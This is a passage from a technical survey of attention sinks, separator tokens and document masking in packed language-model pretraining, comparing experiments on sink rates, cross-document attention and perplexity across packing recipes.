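Randomising the first two tokens moved the sink to the second token, which had a sink rate of 14.08%, compared with 1.98% for the first. Randomising the second token alone left the sink on the first, at 20.99%. In another set of runs, every sequence had the same token at its second or third position, and the sink always formed on that token.

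Visibility alone does not easily explain these results, because the first token was visible to every later token in all of these runs. A token is also more likely to become the attention sink if it is always the same. This matters for packing because the training recipe determines whether sequences and documents begin with a consistent token or whatever word comes next.

### Masks and start tokens tested together

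A 2025 packing experiment, whose results are discussed in *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026), varied both the mask and the start token. The experimenters trained Llama-style models with roughly 120 million parameters on 30 billion tokens, in sequences of 2,048 tokens. An end-of-text token followed every document, and some models also had a beginning-of-sequence token before every document. In the table, "start token" refers to this beginning-of-sequence token, and "fixed" means that it also occupied the first position of every training sequence. The experimenters then measured the first token's sink rate and the loss, with and without a start token in front of the test text.

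| Mask in training | Start token in training | Test input | Sink rate (%) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal only | None | End-of-text token, then text | 65.10 | 2.69 |
| Causal only | None | Text | 65.15 | 2.70 |
| Causal only | Fixed | Start token, then text | 90.84 | 2.69 |
| Causal only | Fixed | Text | 0.05 | 7.56 |
| Document mask | None | Text | 28.23 | 2.67 |
| Document mask | Before each document | Start token, then text | 83.33 | 2.67 |
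| Document mask | Before each document | Text | 50.24 | 2.68 |
| Document mask | Fixed | Start token, then text | 90.56 | 2.67 |
| Document mask | Fixed | Text | 0.00 | 7.78 |

The start token affected the sink rate more than the mask did. Without a start token, the document mask lowered the rate from about 65% to 28%. The rate was 83% with a start token before each document, and about 91% under either mask with a fixed start token.

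The models trained with a fixed start token also came to depend on it. Without it at test time, the sink disappeared and the loss rose from about 2.7 to more than 7.5. The causal model's perplexity rose from about 15 to about 1,900.

Removing the start token did much less harm to the model trained with a document mask and a start token before each document. Its sink rate fell only to 50% and its loss hardly changed. This is probably because packing cuts some documents in two and the second part begins without a start token, so the model was trained on some texts without one. A fixed start token removes such texts from training.

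### Why the document mask may weaken sinks

The drop from 65% to 28% may occur because a document mask shortens the context. In a sequence of 2,048 tokens, the causal mask lets a token attend to 1,024.5 tokens on average, including itself. If the sequence holds eight documents of 256 tokens each, a document mask reduces the average to 128.5.

Shorter contexts produce weaker sinks. The same experimenters trained models on 5 billion tokens each, with context lengths from 128 to 2,048 tokens. Sinks were almost absent at 128 tokens and much more common at the longer lengths, although all the models reached similar losses. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) also name the distribution of context lengths in training as one of the main causes of sinks. Extending this finding to document masks is an inference, because the packing experiment did not vary document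 length.

Short contexts cannot be the whole explanation, because the document mask shortens the context just as much when documents have a start token, and the sink rate is then 83% or more. The missing start token must also matter. Under a causal mask alone, the first word of a sequence usually belongs to a document unrelated to most of the later tokens, so the model loses little by using that word as an empty sink. Under a document mask, the first word belongs to the same text as the later tokens, so its content is worth keeping. This is again an inference.

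Peng and colleagues make the related argument that a model has to learn only one prediction for what follows a start token, because that token is always the same. If an ordinary word comes first, the right prediction depends on the word, and learning it interferes with forming the sink. In their models with about a billion parameters, the sink rate after 20 billion training tokens was 36.33% with a start token and 10.34% without one. After 100 billion tokens, the rates were 76.58% and 79.89%. If the same holds under a document mask, the 28% in the packing experiment might have risen with longer training.

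Some current models use the recipe with the weakest sinks in that experiment. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Beam's packing program separates documents with a single end-of-text token at each document's true end and applies a document mask. But Beam's sequences are eight times as long as those in the experiment, so the 28% figure may not apply to Beam.

### What makes a first token different

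A token does not become a sink just because it is the earliest one visible. Gu and colleagues trained models with a sliding window, which lets each token attend only to a fixed number of recent tokens. For a token far into the text, the earliest visible token is the one at the edge of its window, and that token usually did not become a sink. The sink stayed on the first token of the whole sequence, for tokens whose window still included it.

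The token at the edge of a window differs from a true first token because it has attended to earlier tokens. To test whether this difference matters, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, changed the mask in the trained 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 so that the token at index 10 could attend only to itself. Later tokens could still attend to everything before them. The isolated token became a new sink, and the same happened in Llama 3.

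Li and colleagues attribute this to averaging. Most tokens average the values of many tokens, which evens out differences between texts. A first token has no other values to average, so its attention output varies more from text to text. An early feed-forward layer, which processes each token separately, turns this difference into very large numbers in a few entries of the token's vector. After the next layer rescales the vector, those few entries dominate it. The first token therefore has nearly the same key in every text, and many heads can learn queries that match it.

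In a test of the role of variation, multiplying the difference between a token's attention output and the average output by a factor also created a sink. Multiplying the whole output by the same factor did not, which rules out the vector's size as the cause.

A document mask lets the first token of each document attend only to itself, the same restriction Li and colleagues imposed on one token. The mask also hides the sinks of earlier documents. Each document's first token should therefore become that document's sink. Li and colleagues did not test packed documents, but their intervention is the closest evidence for this conclusion.

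Which token comes first matters little in most models. Sun and colleagues tried every vocabulary token in first position in seven Llama and Qwen models, and between 98.4% and 99.9% of the tokens developed the very large entries there. Periods and line breaks sometimes develop these entries later in a text too, because in early layers these tokens attend mostly to themselves and so resemble a first token.

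Peng and colleagues found that the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 also forms attention sinks without its start token. Removing the token lowered the sink rate from 93.69% to 89.40%, and the drop occurred only in the first two layers. In the remaining layers, the rate was 95.39% with the token and 95.35% without it. In a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, removing the start token cut the sink rate from 87.45% to 1.87%.

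Peng and colleagues attribute Mistral's dependence to sliding-window attention, which leaves the start token outside the window in long texts. The packing experiment shows that a fixed start token can produce the same collapse without a sliding window. But the loss rose sharply in the packing experiment, whereas in Mistral it fell slightly, from 2.44 to 2.39, so the two models probably used their start tokens differently.

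### Other routes to a sink

Attention sinks can also form without relying on very large entries. Sun and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters and added an extra normalisation step to one of them that limits the size of the entries. The largest entry fell from 3,818 to 520, but the sink rate barely changed, from 46.0% to 44.7%.

GPT-2's attention sink depends on the learned position vectors that the model, like BERT, adds to each token's own vector. In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) found that tokens in the second half of a text gave the first position an average attention weight of 0.563. Erasing the first token's own vector barely changed the average (0.561), but replacing its position vector with that of the second token reduced it to 0.017. This is consistent with an earlier result from Gu and colleagues, who tested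 texts made of one repeated token. The sink vanished in Llama and Mistral models, which cannot tell the copies apart, but GPT2-XL still had a sink rate of 62.28%.

In models like GPT-2, where the first position's vector creates the sink, resetting positions in a packed sequence would be important. The reset gives every document's first token that vector. With continuous numbering, only the first document gets it, and a model trained that way would need another way to form sinks in later documents. Models with RoPE have no such vectors, so the reset should matter much less for them.

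A theoretical result also points to the first token. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, follow how content accumulates over many attention layers. If $A^{(t)}$ is the table of attention weights in layer *t*, the share of token *i*'s content that comes from token *j* is

$$\big(A^{(t)} A^{(t-1)} \cdots A^{(0)}\big)_{ij}$$

Under a causal mask, the share of each token's content that comes from the first token provably approaches one as the number of layers grows. For example, if every token attends evenly to itself and all earlier tokens, the third token gets 0.33 of its content from the first token after one layer, 0.61 after two and 0.79 after three. The share grows because the third token receives the first token's content both directly and through the second token.

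With a document mask, every $A^{(t)}$ is block-diagonal, and so is the product of these matrices. The theorem then applies to each document separately, and the content converges on that document's first token. The proof covers a simplified network made only of attention layers. It also concerns content accumulated over many layers, so it does not by itself predict a strong column in any single head's attention map.

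### One stripe or several

If "The cat sat", "Prices rose" and "Add two eggs" are packed into one sequence, a causal mask alone should produce one vertical stripe in the attention map, running through all eight rows in the column for "The". A document mask should produce three shorter stripes, covering three rows in the column for "The", two in the column for "Prices" and three in the column for "Add". If each document has a start token, the stripes should fall on those tokens and be stronger. AnchorAttention allows a single long stripe because it lets all documents attend to one shared first token, though it prevents them from attending to each other's remaining tokens.

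These expectations come from the mechanisms above. The packing experiment measured sinks on single texts and did not count stripes in packed sequences. Real attention maps may also have extra stripes at periods and line breaks, or no stripes. In models with gated attention, which can scale down a head's output directly, Peng and colleagues measured sink rates below 1%.

Under a causal mask alone, the long stripe also makes cross-document attention harder to measure. The distraction proportion is the share of a token's attention that goes to unrelated documents, and the spare weight that "eggs" puts on "The" counts towards it. But if "The" serves as a sink with a value near zero, it passes on very little of its document's content.

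## How much attention goes to an unrelated earlier document?

In the best-known measurement, about half of each token's attention went to the unrelated document before its own, even 256 tokens after the boundary. This figure probably overstates how much the tokens used that document's content, because it includes attention to the first token of the sequence, the usual attention sink. Models trained without a document mask learn to use the separator, but there is little direct evidence on how individual heads treat the boundary.

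### Two documents and a separator

Zhao and colleagues tested whether a model can ignore irrelevant text before an end-of-text token, as Brown, Mann and colleagues had assumed for GPT-3. They used their own models with 1.3 billion parameters, 24 layers and 16 heads per layer, trained on 150 billion tokens from SlimPajama.

Three of the four training recipes used only a causal mask and differed in which documents shared a sequence. Random packing drew documents from the whole dataset. Single-source packing drew them from one source at a time, such as Wikipedia or GitHub. Retrieval packing used BM25, a standard keyword-matching method, to follow each document with the most similar one from a buffer of 3,072 documents. The fourth recipe used a document mask.

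For each test, they joined two random documents from the validation data with a separator between them. The first document was 256 tokens long. For a token at position *p* of the second document, the distraction proportion in layer *l* is

$$D(l,p) = \sum_{i=1}^{256} \bar{a}^{\,l}_{p,i}$$

where $\bar{a}^{\,l}_{p,i}$ is the attention weight that this token gives to token *i* of the first document, averaged over the heads of the layer. All the models ran with a causal mask alone during the test, since a document mask would have made the proportion zero by construction. The results are averages over 4,096 examples.

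When an end-of-text token separated the documents, the causally masked models' distraction proportion fell as the second document went on. At the 256th token it was still 45% to 52%, averaged over layers. The model trained with retrieval packing had a lower proportion than the other two. Random packing gave a higher proportion on GitHub code than on Wikipedia text.

Zhao and colleagues plot the first and last layers separately, but they draw their conclusions from the average over all layers. Very different behaviour across heads and layers can produce the same average. An average of 50% could mean that every head divides its attention equally between the two documents, or that half the heads attend almost only to the first document and the other half almost only to the second.

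To compare the document-masked model with the others, they replaced the end-of-text token with a newline. Under a document mask, the end-of-text token is the last token in its document, so no later token attends to it during training. A test with that token between two documents would therefore give the masked model an input it had never learned to handle. A newline often occurs in the middle of a document, so every model has learned to handle text on both sides of it.

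The masked model had the lowest distraction proportion both in this comparison and in the tests that kept the end-of-text token, so the choice of separator does not explain its lead. The newline still puts the other models at a disadvantage, because it removes the boundary cue they were trained with.

### What even attention would give

A proportion of 50% sounds high, but the first document also makes up half of the available tokens at that point. If a token spread its attention evenly over everything it could attend to, the distraction proportion would be 256/(256 + *p*), ignoring the separator. Appendix E of the paper by Zhao and colleagues plots this baseline, along with tests in which the first document was 512 tokens long. Even attention would give these proportions:

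| Position in the second document | First document of 256 tokens | First document of 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| 64 | 80.0% | 88.9% |
| 128 | 66.7% | 80.0% |
| 256 | 50.0% | 66.7% |

The measured 45% to 52% at position 256 is therefore about what even attention would produce. However, Zhao and colleagues describe the models as much better than the even baseline in the tests on Wikipedia and GitHub. Both results can be true if the gap between the models and the baseline is wider earlier in the second document, where the baseline is much higher, averaging 69% over the first 256 positions.

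Attention to the first document can fall below the baseline even if the model doesn't recognise the boundary, because many heads favour recent tokens. For example, a head that always spread its attention over the latest 64 tokens would give the first document none from position 64 of the second document onwards.

A better control would be a single continuous document of 512 tokens. The share of attention from its second half to its first half reflects the same preference for recent tokens and the same attention sink. If an unrelated first half received about as much attention as a related one, the model would not be treating the two differently. Zhao and colleagues do not report this comparison.

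### Subtracting the sink

Appendix E varies the text source, the separator and the length of the first document, but it does not separate out the attention sink on the first token, which counts towards the distraction proportion.

If the first token receives a share *s* of the attention and the distraction proportion is *D*, the other unrelated tokens receive this share of what remains:

$$D' = \frac{D - s}{1 - s}$$

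Suppose the distraction proportion is 50% and the first token alone receives 30%. The other 255 unrelated tokens then receive 20 of the remaining 70 percentage points, or about 29%. Even attention over the remaining tokens would give them 50% at position 256. The same total of 50% can therefore come from a model that mostly attends to the right document:

| Hypothetical share of the first token | Share of the remaining attention that goes to unrelated tokens |
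|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 10% | 44% |
| 30% | 29% |
| 45% | 9% |

A sink of 30% would not be unusual. Ran-Milo and colleagues measured 56% for GPT-2's first position, which is more than the whole distraction proportion. But that figure comes from texts of only 40 tokens and excludes the layers where sinks are weakest, so it can't be assumed to hold for the models that Zhao and colleagues trained.

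Sinks could also explain differences in distraction proportion between training recipes. Suppose two models both give unrelated tokens 29% of the attention that remains after the sink. If the sink receives 23% of the attention in one model and 33% in the other, their distraction proportions, which include the sink, are about 45% and 52%, and the difference comes entirely from the sink.

This matters most for the document-masked model. In the packing experiment in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025), using a document mask without start tokens more than halved the first token's sink rate. Zhao and colleagues also packed documents without start tokens, so their masked model may have had a weaker sink. That would lower its distraction proportion even if it were no better at recognising relevant text.

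The sink cannot be the whole explanation, however, because lengthening the first document from 256 to 512 tokens raised the distraction proportion. A longer document still has only one sink token, and its extra tokens compete with the sink for attention, so most of the increase must have come from the other unrelated tokens.

### Measurements with several documents

An earlier study found that attention did not favour the right document at all. Tworkowski, Staniszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Focused Transformer*, gave one layer of a model access to keys and values from *d* stretches of text. One stretch was the preceding part of the current document, and the others came from unrelated documents. They then measured how much of the attention to these stretches went to the right one:

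$$r_d = \frac{\sum_j w_{1j}}{\sum_{i=1}^{d}\sum_j w_{ij}}$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the attention weight on token *j* of stretch *i*, and stretch 1 comes from the current document. In a standard transformer, $r_d$, the share of this attention that goes to stretch 1 when there are *d* stretches, was about 1/*d*. With eight stretches, stretch 1 would receive about 12.5%.

Tworkowski and colleagues explain that standard training does not reward a model for distinguishing keys from different documents. When they included unrelated text during training, the model learned to concentrate its attention on the right text, at least in a layer trained for it.

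The test differs from a packed sequence in several ways. The stretches did not follow one another with separators between them, so the model had no boundary cue. The measure also leaves out attention to the current stretch, where most of the useful information may be. Because the model processed the stretches separately, each may have had its own attention sink, which would make the split more even.

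*SIFT* (2026), a study of prompts that contain several retrieved documents, finds that 99.6% of the attention weights between documents are below 0.01. An earlier document could still receive a large share of the attention, because a few higher weights can add up to one. If the earlier document has 1,000 tokens, each later token gives an average of four of them a weight of 0.01 or more, and one of those four could be a sink that receives half of the later token's attention.

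*SIFT* uses the tokens that received much attention within their own document to predict 80% of the places where later documents attend strongly. It attributes this pattern to the important content those tokens carry, but attention sinks would produce the same pattern, since tokens in every document attend to them.

*Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts* (2025) uses prompts with 20 documents, one of which contains the answer to a question. For each head, it measures separately how much attention the answer's tokens give to the relevant document, the irrelevant documents and the sink at the start. The other measurements don't make this distinction. Applying it to a packed sequence would show how much of the distraction proportion comes from the sink.

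### What separator tokens do

The clearest evidence that models use the separator comes from replacing it. Zhao and colleagues report these changes after putting a newline in place of the end-of-text token:

| Training recipe | Change in perplexity | Change in distraction proportion |
|---|---|---|
| Random packing | +14.6% | +3.4% |
| Single-source packing | +15.3% | +4.6% |
| Retrieval packing | +13.5% | +4.6% |
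| Document mask | −0.7% | −0.6% |

So the three models trained without a document mask had learned something from the separator, as Brown and colleagues expected. The masked model, which had never seen text continue after an end-of-text token, did slightly better with a newline.

Perplexity rises partly because a newline often comes before a continuation of the same text, so a model gives the opening words of a new document a low probability. These words are unlikely to account for the whole rise. A 14.6% rise in perplexity corresponds to an extra loss of 0.136 nats per token, or about 35 nats in total if the average covers 256 tokens. Going from certainty to a random guess among 32,000 tokens would add only 10.4 nats on a single token, so the increase must come from several tokens at least.

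The change in attention is small by comparison. If the percentages are relative, like those for perplexity, a 4.6% rise from a proportion of 50% is only 2.3 percentage points. The separator seems to help prediction mostly in ways other than reducing attention to the earlier document. It might, for example, change the later tokens' own vectors so that they depend less on information from that document.

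Separators can also receive a lot of attention themselves. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, studied the 144 attention heads of a BERT model on 1,000 Wikipedia passages. Each passage had up to 128 tokens and contained two consecutive paragraphs, with a separator token after each. In layers 6 to 10, the two separators received more than half of all attention. They would have received about 1/64 if attention had been spread evenly across the tokens.

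Clark and colleagues suggested that a head attends to a separator when the head's function does not apply. In one head, for example, the direct objects of verbs attended to their verbs, and words other than nouns mostly attended to the separator. They doubted that each separator collected a summary of its paragraph for other tokens to use, because more than 90% of the separators' own attention went to themselves and each other.

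To test this idea, they calculated how much the loss would change if each attention weight changed slightly. From layer 5 onwards, changing the attention to separators would have barely changed the loss, although the weights were large. BERT's separators thus behaved much like the first-token sinks of later models. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020) summarises a related finding that special tokens seem less important when each attention weight is multiplied by the size of the vector it applies to.

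The formula for the distraction proportion also omits the separator, since it covers only the 256 tokens of the first document and the *p* tokens of the second. In a causal model, this matters if the separator receives a lot of attention, because the result then depends on which document the separator is counted in. The separator probably does not replace the first token as the main sink, though. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, adding start tokens only as boundary markers had little effect on the first token's sink under a causal mask.

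Separators can also carry information from the text before them. *SepLLM* (2024) reports that punctuation marks such as commas and periods receive more attention than nouns and verbs. It also describes models trained so that each token could attend only to the first few tokens, the separators and its close neighbours. Any other information from distant text had to pass through the separators. In a packed sequence, attention to the end-of-text token could bring in information from the unrelated document before it. The distraction proportion would leave out this attention if the separator were counted as part of the second document.

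### Do models learn boundaries without a mask?

Learned boundary behaviour is a change in attention at document boundaries that comes from the model's weights rather than a mask. There appears to be no detailed head-by-head study of it in ordinary causal models such as GPT-2. The available evidence comes from BERT, from boundaries inside documents, and from a model with an unusual form of attention.

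BERT had no mask between the two texts in its input, yet some heads attended mostly within each text. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019) sorted about 400 attention maps by hand into five types. One type, which appeared in tasks with two distinct sentences, was a block pattern in which tokens attended mainly within their own sentence. BERT also adds a vector to each token that marks which text it belongs to, so its heads had a more direct cue than a separator.

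*Telling BERT's full story* (2020) traced how much each input token contributed to the vectors in later layers. In the early layers, tokens gathered information mainly from their own side of the separator between BERT's two input texts, but this pattern was not visible beyond layer 4. Mixing the two texts in later layers makes sense for BERT because many of its tasks require comparing them. It makes less sense for a model trained on unrelated documents.

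Causal models respond to boundary cues inside a document. *The Announcement Carries the Cue* tested five models with 0.6 to 8.2 billion parameters on books. Deleting a chapter heading raised all five models' loss on the chapter's prose, by 0.22 to 0.58 thousandths of a nat per byte (a nat is the unit of loss computed with natural logarithms). Changing the heading from Markdown notation to plain text had no measurable effect. The increase is tiny, and the text before a chapter break is still relevant to what follows, so this result is weak evidence on whether models stop attending to an unrelated document.

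The most direct evidence comes from Liu (2026), in *First Passage Attention*, who trained a model with 110 million parameters on documents from SlimPajama. Each document had a start token and an end token, and there was no document mask. Instead, every head could learn to add a penalty to its attention scores:

$$b_{ij} = \beta \min\Big(0,\ \min_{j<u\le i}\phi_u - \psi_j\Big)$$

The head computes a number $\phi_u$ at every token and a level $\psi_j$ for every key. Key *j* has no penalty as long as $\phi$ stays at or above $\psi_j$ at every later token up to token *i*. Otherwise, the penalty is proportional to the furthest $\phi$ has fallen below $\psi_j$, scaled by a learned strength $\beta$, and it never shrinks at later tokens. A head can therefore learn an approximate document mask by making $\phi$ drop sharply at the end of each document.

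Liu identified nine "document heads" among the model's 144 heads, defined as heads that left at least 80% of the keys within a document with little or no penalty, but at most 5% of the keys across a boundary. Seven heads already met this definition less than a third of the way through training. In one example from a head in layer 4, the end token effectively removed 36 of the 39 preceding keys, and the next document's start token removed the other three.

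Across the model's layers, between 0.2% and 10% of attention went to earlier documents, compared with 42% if attention had been spread evenly. Much of this difference may be unrelated to document boundaries, because 90 of the 144 heads typically kept a key available for fewer than 64 positions and so would rarely reach an earlier document anyway. The document heads are better evidence that boundaries matter, since they treated keys differently on the two sides of a boundary.

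When Liu removed the penalty from the trained model, the share of attention going to earlier documents rose to between 10% and 21%. This does not show what an ordinary transformer would do, because the model had come to depend on the penalty. Removing it raised the loss from 2.82 to 7.83.

These were exploratory checks on 12 sequences from a single training run. They show that a model can learn an approximate document mask just by predicting the next token in unmasked packed sequences, at least when its attention has a mechanism for discarding earlier keys. Liu also trained a model with ordinary softmax attention on the same data, but the boundary analysis covers only the model with the penalty.

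## Does blocking attention between unrelated documents make better models?

Blocking attention between unrelated documents makes better models in most direct comparisons, but the size of the gain varies widely. In the most detailed experiment, which used models with 1.3 billion parameters, a document mask lowered perplexity by 8% to 11%. Meta found that the mask made little difference in the main pre-training of its much larger Llama 3 models, but mattered when the sequences became very long. Some of the benefit may come from the mask shortening the context rather than from removing unrelated text.

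### An early comparison in RoBERTa

Facebook researchers studied a version of this question in 2019 while developing RoBERTa, a retrained version of BERT. They filled each input with consecutive sentences, up to 512 tokens. When an input reached the end of a document, they either continued it into the next document after a separator token or ended it there, and they compared the two methods.

Stopping inputs at the end of a document gave slightly better results than letting them continue into the next one. The score on RACE, a set of reading questions from school exams, was 65.6 instead of 64.8, and the score on SQuAD 2.0, which asks questions about Wikipedia passages, was 79.7 instead of 79.1. The researchers still let inputs cross document boundaries in their later experiments, because stopping early produced batches of varying size.

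Neither version used a document mask. Their inputs differed in length as well as content, so comparing them gives only a rough idea of what a mask would do.

### Four training recipes compared

Zhao and colleagues ran the most detailed comparison, using the four recipes whose distraction proportions they also measured. Three recipes used only a causal mask, with random, single-source or retrieval packing, and the fourth used a document mask. They trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model with each recipe at two window lengths, 2,048 tokens (2K) and 8,192 tokens (8K), always on the same documents.

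They then measured perplexity on held-out documents, one document at a time. These are the averages over SlimPajama's seven sources:

| Training recipe | 2K window | 8K window |
|---|---|---|
| Random packing | 9.17 | 9.07 |
| Single-source packing | 8.83 | 8.85 |
| Retrieval packing | 8.55 | 8.29 |
| Document mask | 8.41 | 8.08 |

Compared with random packing, the document mask lowered perplexity by about 8% at 2K and 11% at 8K, or roughly 0.09 and 0.12 nats of loss per token. The model's top prediction was correct for 60.5% of tokens at 2K, up from 59.5%, and for 60.3% at 8K, up from 59.0%.

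Single-source packing may be a closer control for the masked model than random packing. Zhao and colleagues measured how unevenly token frequencies are distributed within the training sequences. On this measure, the masked model's sequences almost exactly match those from single-source packing, which suggests they were packed the same way. Compared with single-source packing, the mask lowered perplexity by about 5% at 2K and 9% at 8K.

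### Which kinds of text gained most

The gains differed greatly between sources. The table below gives the 8K results. The average document lengths are calculated from the document count and token share that Zhao and colleagues list for each source.

| Source | Average length in tokens | Random packing | Document mask | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 1,490 | 7.50 | 5.01 | 33% |
| Wikipedia | 810 | 7.01 | 6.07 | 13% |
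| C4 (web pages) | 520 | 14.42 | 13.17 | 9% |
| StackExchange | 680 | 8.63 | 7.89 | 9% |
| CommonCrawl (web pages) | 1,820 | 9.65 | 8.99 | 7% |
| Books | 132,000 | 11.34 | 10.70 | 6% |
| ArXiv | 18,000 | 4.91 | 4.71 | 4% |

Books and ArXiv papers gained least, which makes sense because they are usually longer than the context window. Most training sequences taken from a book contain only that book's text, so a document mask rarely affects them. Books still gained 6%, probably because the model uses the same parameters for every source and learned better from the other text.

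Perplexity on GitHub files fell by a third, although they are about as long as the web pages in CommonCrawl, so length does not explain the result for code. Packing code only with other code lowered perplexity from 7.50 to 7.01, while retrieval packing lowered it to 5.46. The main problem therefore seems to have been unrelated code rather than prose mixed in with code, possibly because programs often repeat exact names, so a name in an unrelated file can be a plausible but wrong prediction.

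### Prompts with examples, recall and reading

Zhao and colleagues also tested the models on three groups of tasks. In-context learning means picking up a task from examples in the prompt, which here meant classifying texts from seven datasets. The closed-book questions came from two sets of factual questions that the model had to answer from memory. The reading tasks supplied one or more passages with each question. The scores are averages within each group:

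| Training recipe | In-context, 2K | In-context, 8K | Closed-book, 2K | Closed-book, 8K | Reading, 2K | Reading, 8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random packing | 63.54 | 62.43 | 10.33 | 7.99 | 30.31 | 29.60 |
| Single-source packing | 65.02 | 65.96 | 11.12 | 7.92 | 30.91 | 30.03 |
| Retrieval packing | 70.91 | 69.47 | 11.34 | 8.23 | 32.42 | 32.71 |
| Document mask | 70.52 | 71.23 | 11.60 | 10.99 | 32.49 | 33.18 |

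(The paper prints an average of 34.54 for retrieval packing on the 8K reading tasks, which would put it ahead of the document mask. The six scores behind that figure average 32.71.)

The document mask beat random packing in every comparison. Its lead over retrieval packing was much smaller, and with a 2K window retrieval packing was slightly ahead on in-context learning and on two tasks with retrieved passages. Retrieval packing also won at both window lengths on HotpotQA, where the model has to combine facts from several passages, by 10.30 to 8.29 at 2K and by 14.46 to 12.60 at 8K.

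Small differences in in-context learning scores are weak evidence, because the scores depend heavily on which examples are in the prompt. On SST-2, a set of film reviews, the masked 2K model scored 73.65, with a standard deviation of 13.61 over 16 sets of examples. At 8K, the masked model scored 72.38 on the same task, compared with 76.01 for random packing.

The document mask's largest relative gain was on closed-book questions at 8K, where it raised the score by three points, or 37.5%. All three models trained with only a causal mask did worse at 8K than at 2K, while the model with the document mask lost only 0.6 points. But each prompt contained 48 example questions for the 8K models and 12 for the 2K models. The longer prompts may have caused part of the decline, so this result could reflect how well a model handles many unrelated examples as well as how much it remembers.

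Another test supports that reading. The 8K models received 30 documents, only one of which contained the answer to the question. The document-masked and retrieval-packed models tended to do better than the other two when that document was at the beginning or in the middle of the prompt. In this test, the masked model was better at ignoring irrelevant text even though its training gave it no practice at ignoring unrelated documents.

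### Smaller gains in other comparisons

Other experiments agree on the direction of the effect but mostly found smaller gains. *KORMo* (2025) describes a Korean and English model with 10.8 billion parameters. Before training it, the developers compared four masks in a model with 1.33 billion parameters, trained on 60 billion tokens of English web text:

| Mask | Average score |
|---|---|
| Causal mask | 43.38 |
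| Causal mask with a sliding window of 1,024 tokens | 43.33 |
| Document mask | 44.48 |
| Document mask with the same sliding window | 43.59 |

The document mask improved all nine scores that make up the average, but more than half of the gain came from two of them. The KORMo team adopted the mask for the final model.

In *KORMo*, the document mask seems to have made no difference when the training text was synthetic. A model trained with the mask averaged 45.66, and one apparently trained with only a causal mask averaged 45.63. The second score comes from a separate test of normalisation methods, and *KORMo* does not compare the two scores directly.

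In the packing experiment in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, the document mask lowered perplexity by only about 3% in models without a start token.

Unlike these experiments, *Sequence Composition in EHR Foundation Model Pretraining* reports how much results vary when the same training recipe is repeated. Its models have about 50 million parameters and learn from hospital records, with each patient's history treated as a document. The researchers trained five models with a mask between patients and five without, using different random seeds, and drew the training windows the same way for both groups.

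The models then predicted events such as death in hospital or return to intensive care. The average F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, rose from 0.420 to 0.430 with the mask. The standard deviations across seeds were 0.017 and 0.015, so a difference of this size could easily be due to chance. Three other measures also rose slightly. With the mask in place, changing how often patients with long and short histories appeared in training had a larger effect, raising F1 to 0.459.

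### Could shorter contexts explain the benefit?

A document mask removes unrelated text, but it also shortens the context the model learns from. Zhao and colleagues attribute the gains to removing distracting text. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) suggest that the shorter context is another important cause.

The experiments used models with 120 million to 1 billion parameters, trained on up to 100 billion tokens with windows from 512 to 16,384 tokens. At every window length, the document mask gave lower perplexity than random packing or retrieval packing. But with all three methods, shorter windows generally gave better results than longer ones. With a document mask and an 8K window, fewer than 1% of contexts reached the full length, so the model was in effect trained mostly on short contexts.

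Shorter windows also helped models trained with a document mask. The mask already blocks all attention between documents, so this gain must have another cause. The tests may exaggerate the advantage, however. Zhu and colleagues measured perplexity with a sliding window of 512 tokens, and the standard benchmarks use fairly short prompts, so neither test measures how well a model uses distant text.

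Zhu and colleagues then developed SkyLadder, a training schedule that starts with short contexts and lengthens them. It cuts each packed sequence into blocks of *w* tokens and applies a causal mask within each block. Counting positions from zero, token *i* may attend to token *j* if

$$\left\lfloor \frac{i}{w} \right\rfloor w \le j \le i$$

The left-hand side is the position where the token's block begins. With *w* = 3, the sequence "The cat sat", "Prices rose", "Add two eggs" is split into the blocks "The cat sat", "Prices rose Add" and "two eggs". Because the splits don't follow document boundaries, "Add" can attend to the unrelated words before it, and "two" cannot attend to "Add" even though both are in the same document.

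In SkyLadder's standard setting, *w* starts at 32 and grows by one token every eight steps until it reaches 8,192, after about 64 billion of the 100 billion training tokens. This improved scores on common benchmarks by up to 3.7% compared with using the full window throughout, so a mask can help even when its blocks aren't based on document boundaries. But short blocks also contain fewer unrelated documents, so some of the gain may still come from reducing attention between them.

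In *KORMo*, a sliding window without a document mask did not improve the average score, which is some evidence against the idea that short contexts are enough. A sliding window is a weaker restriction than a document mask, since information from further back can still reach a token through several layers. Tokens just after a document boundary can also still attend to the unrelated text before it.

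A more direct test would compare a document mask with a mask that has blocks of the same lengths in shuffled order, so the blocks don't line up with the documents. Both masks would shorten the context by about the same amount, but only the document mask would remove all the unrelated text.

### Very long sequences

The mask appears to matter more when developers extend a model to long contexts. Meta used it in Llama 3, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the mask had "limited impact" in standard pre-training, with sequences of 8,192 tokens, but was important in continued pre-training on very long sequences. The paper gives no figures for either finding.

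*How to Train Long-Context Language Models (Effectively)* (2024) compared two ways of continuing to train the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on sequences of 64,000 tokens. One let the model attend to the whole sequence, with a special token between documents, and the other used a document mask. The mask improved results on both long and short texts. Wang and colleagues found a modest gain with Llama 2.

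One likely reason is that a longer window holds more documents. Documents in Zhao and colleagues' data average about 1,080 tokens, so a 2K window holds about two, an 8K window seven or eight, and a 131,072-token window more than 120. If a token near the end of the longest window spread its attention evenly, more than 99% of that attention would go to unrelated text.

Context extension is also short compared with the rest of pre-training. According to *The Announcement Carries the Cue*, Llama 3 trained on 15.6 trillion tokens at a context length of 8,192 and about 800 billion in the long-context stage. A model has less time in that stage to learn to ignore a hundred earlier documents. This explanation is plausible, but none of these experiments tests it.

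Developers of long-context models often choose training data with more long documents. Each sequence then contains fewer documents, so the document mask has less effect. If a single book fills a 128,000-token sequence, attention is the same with or without the mask.

### Models that attend in both directions

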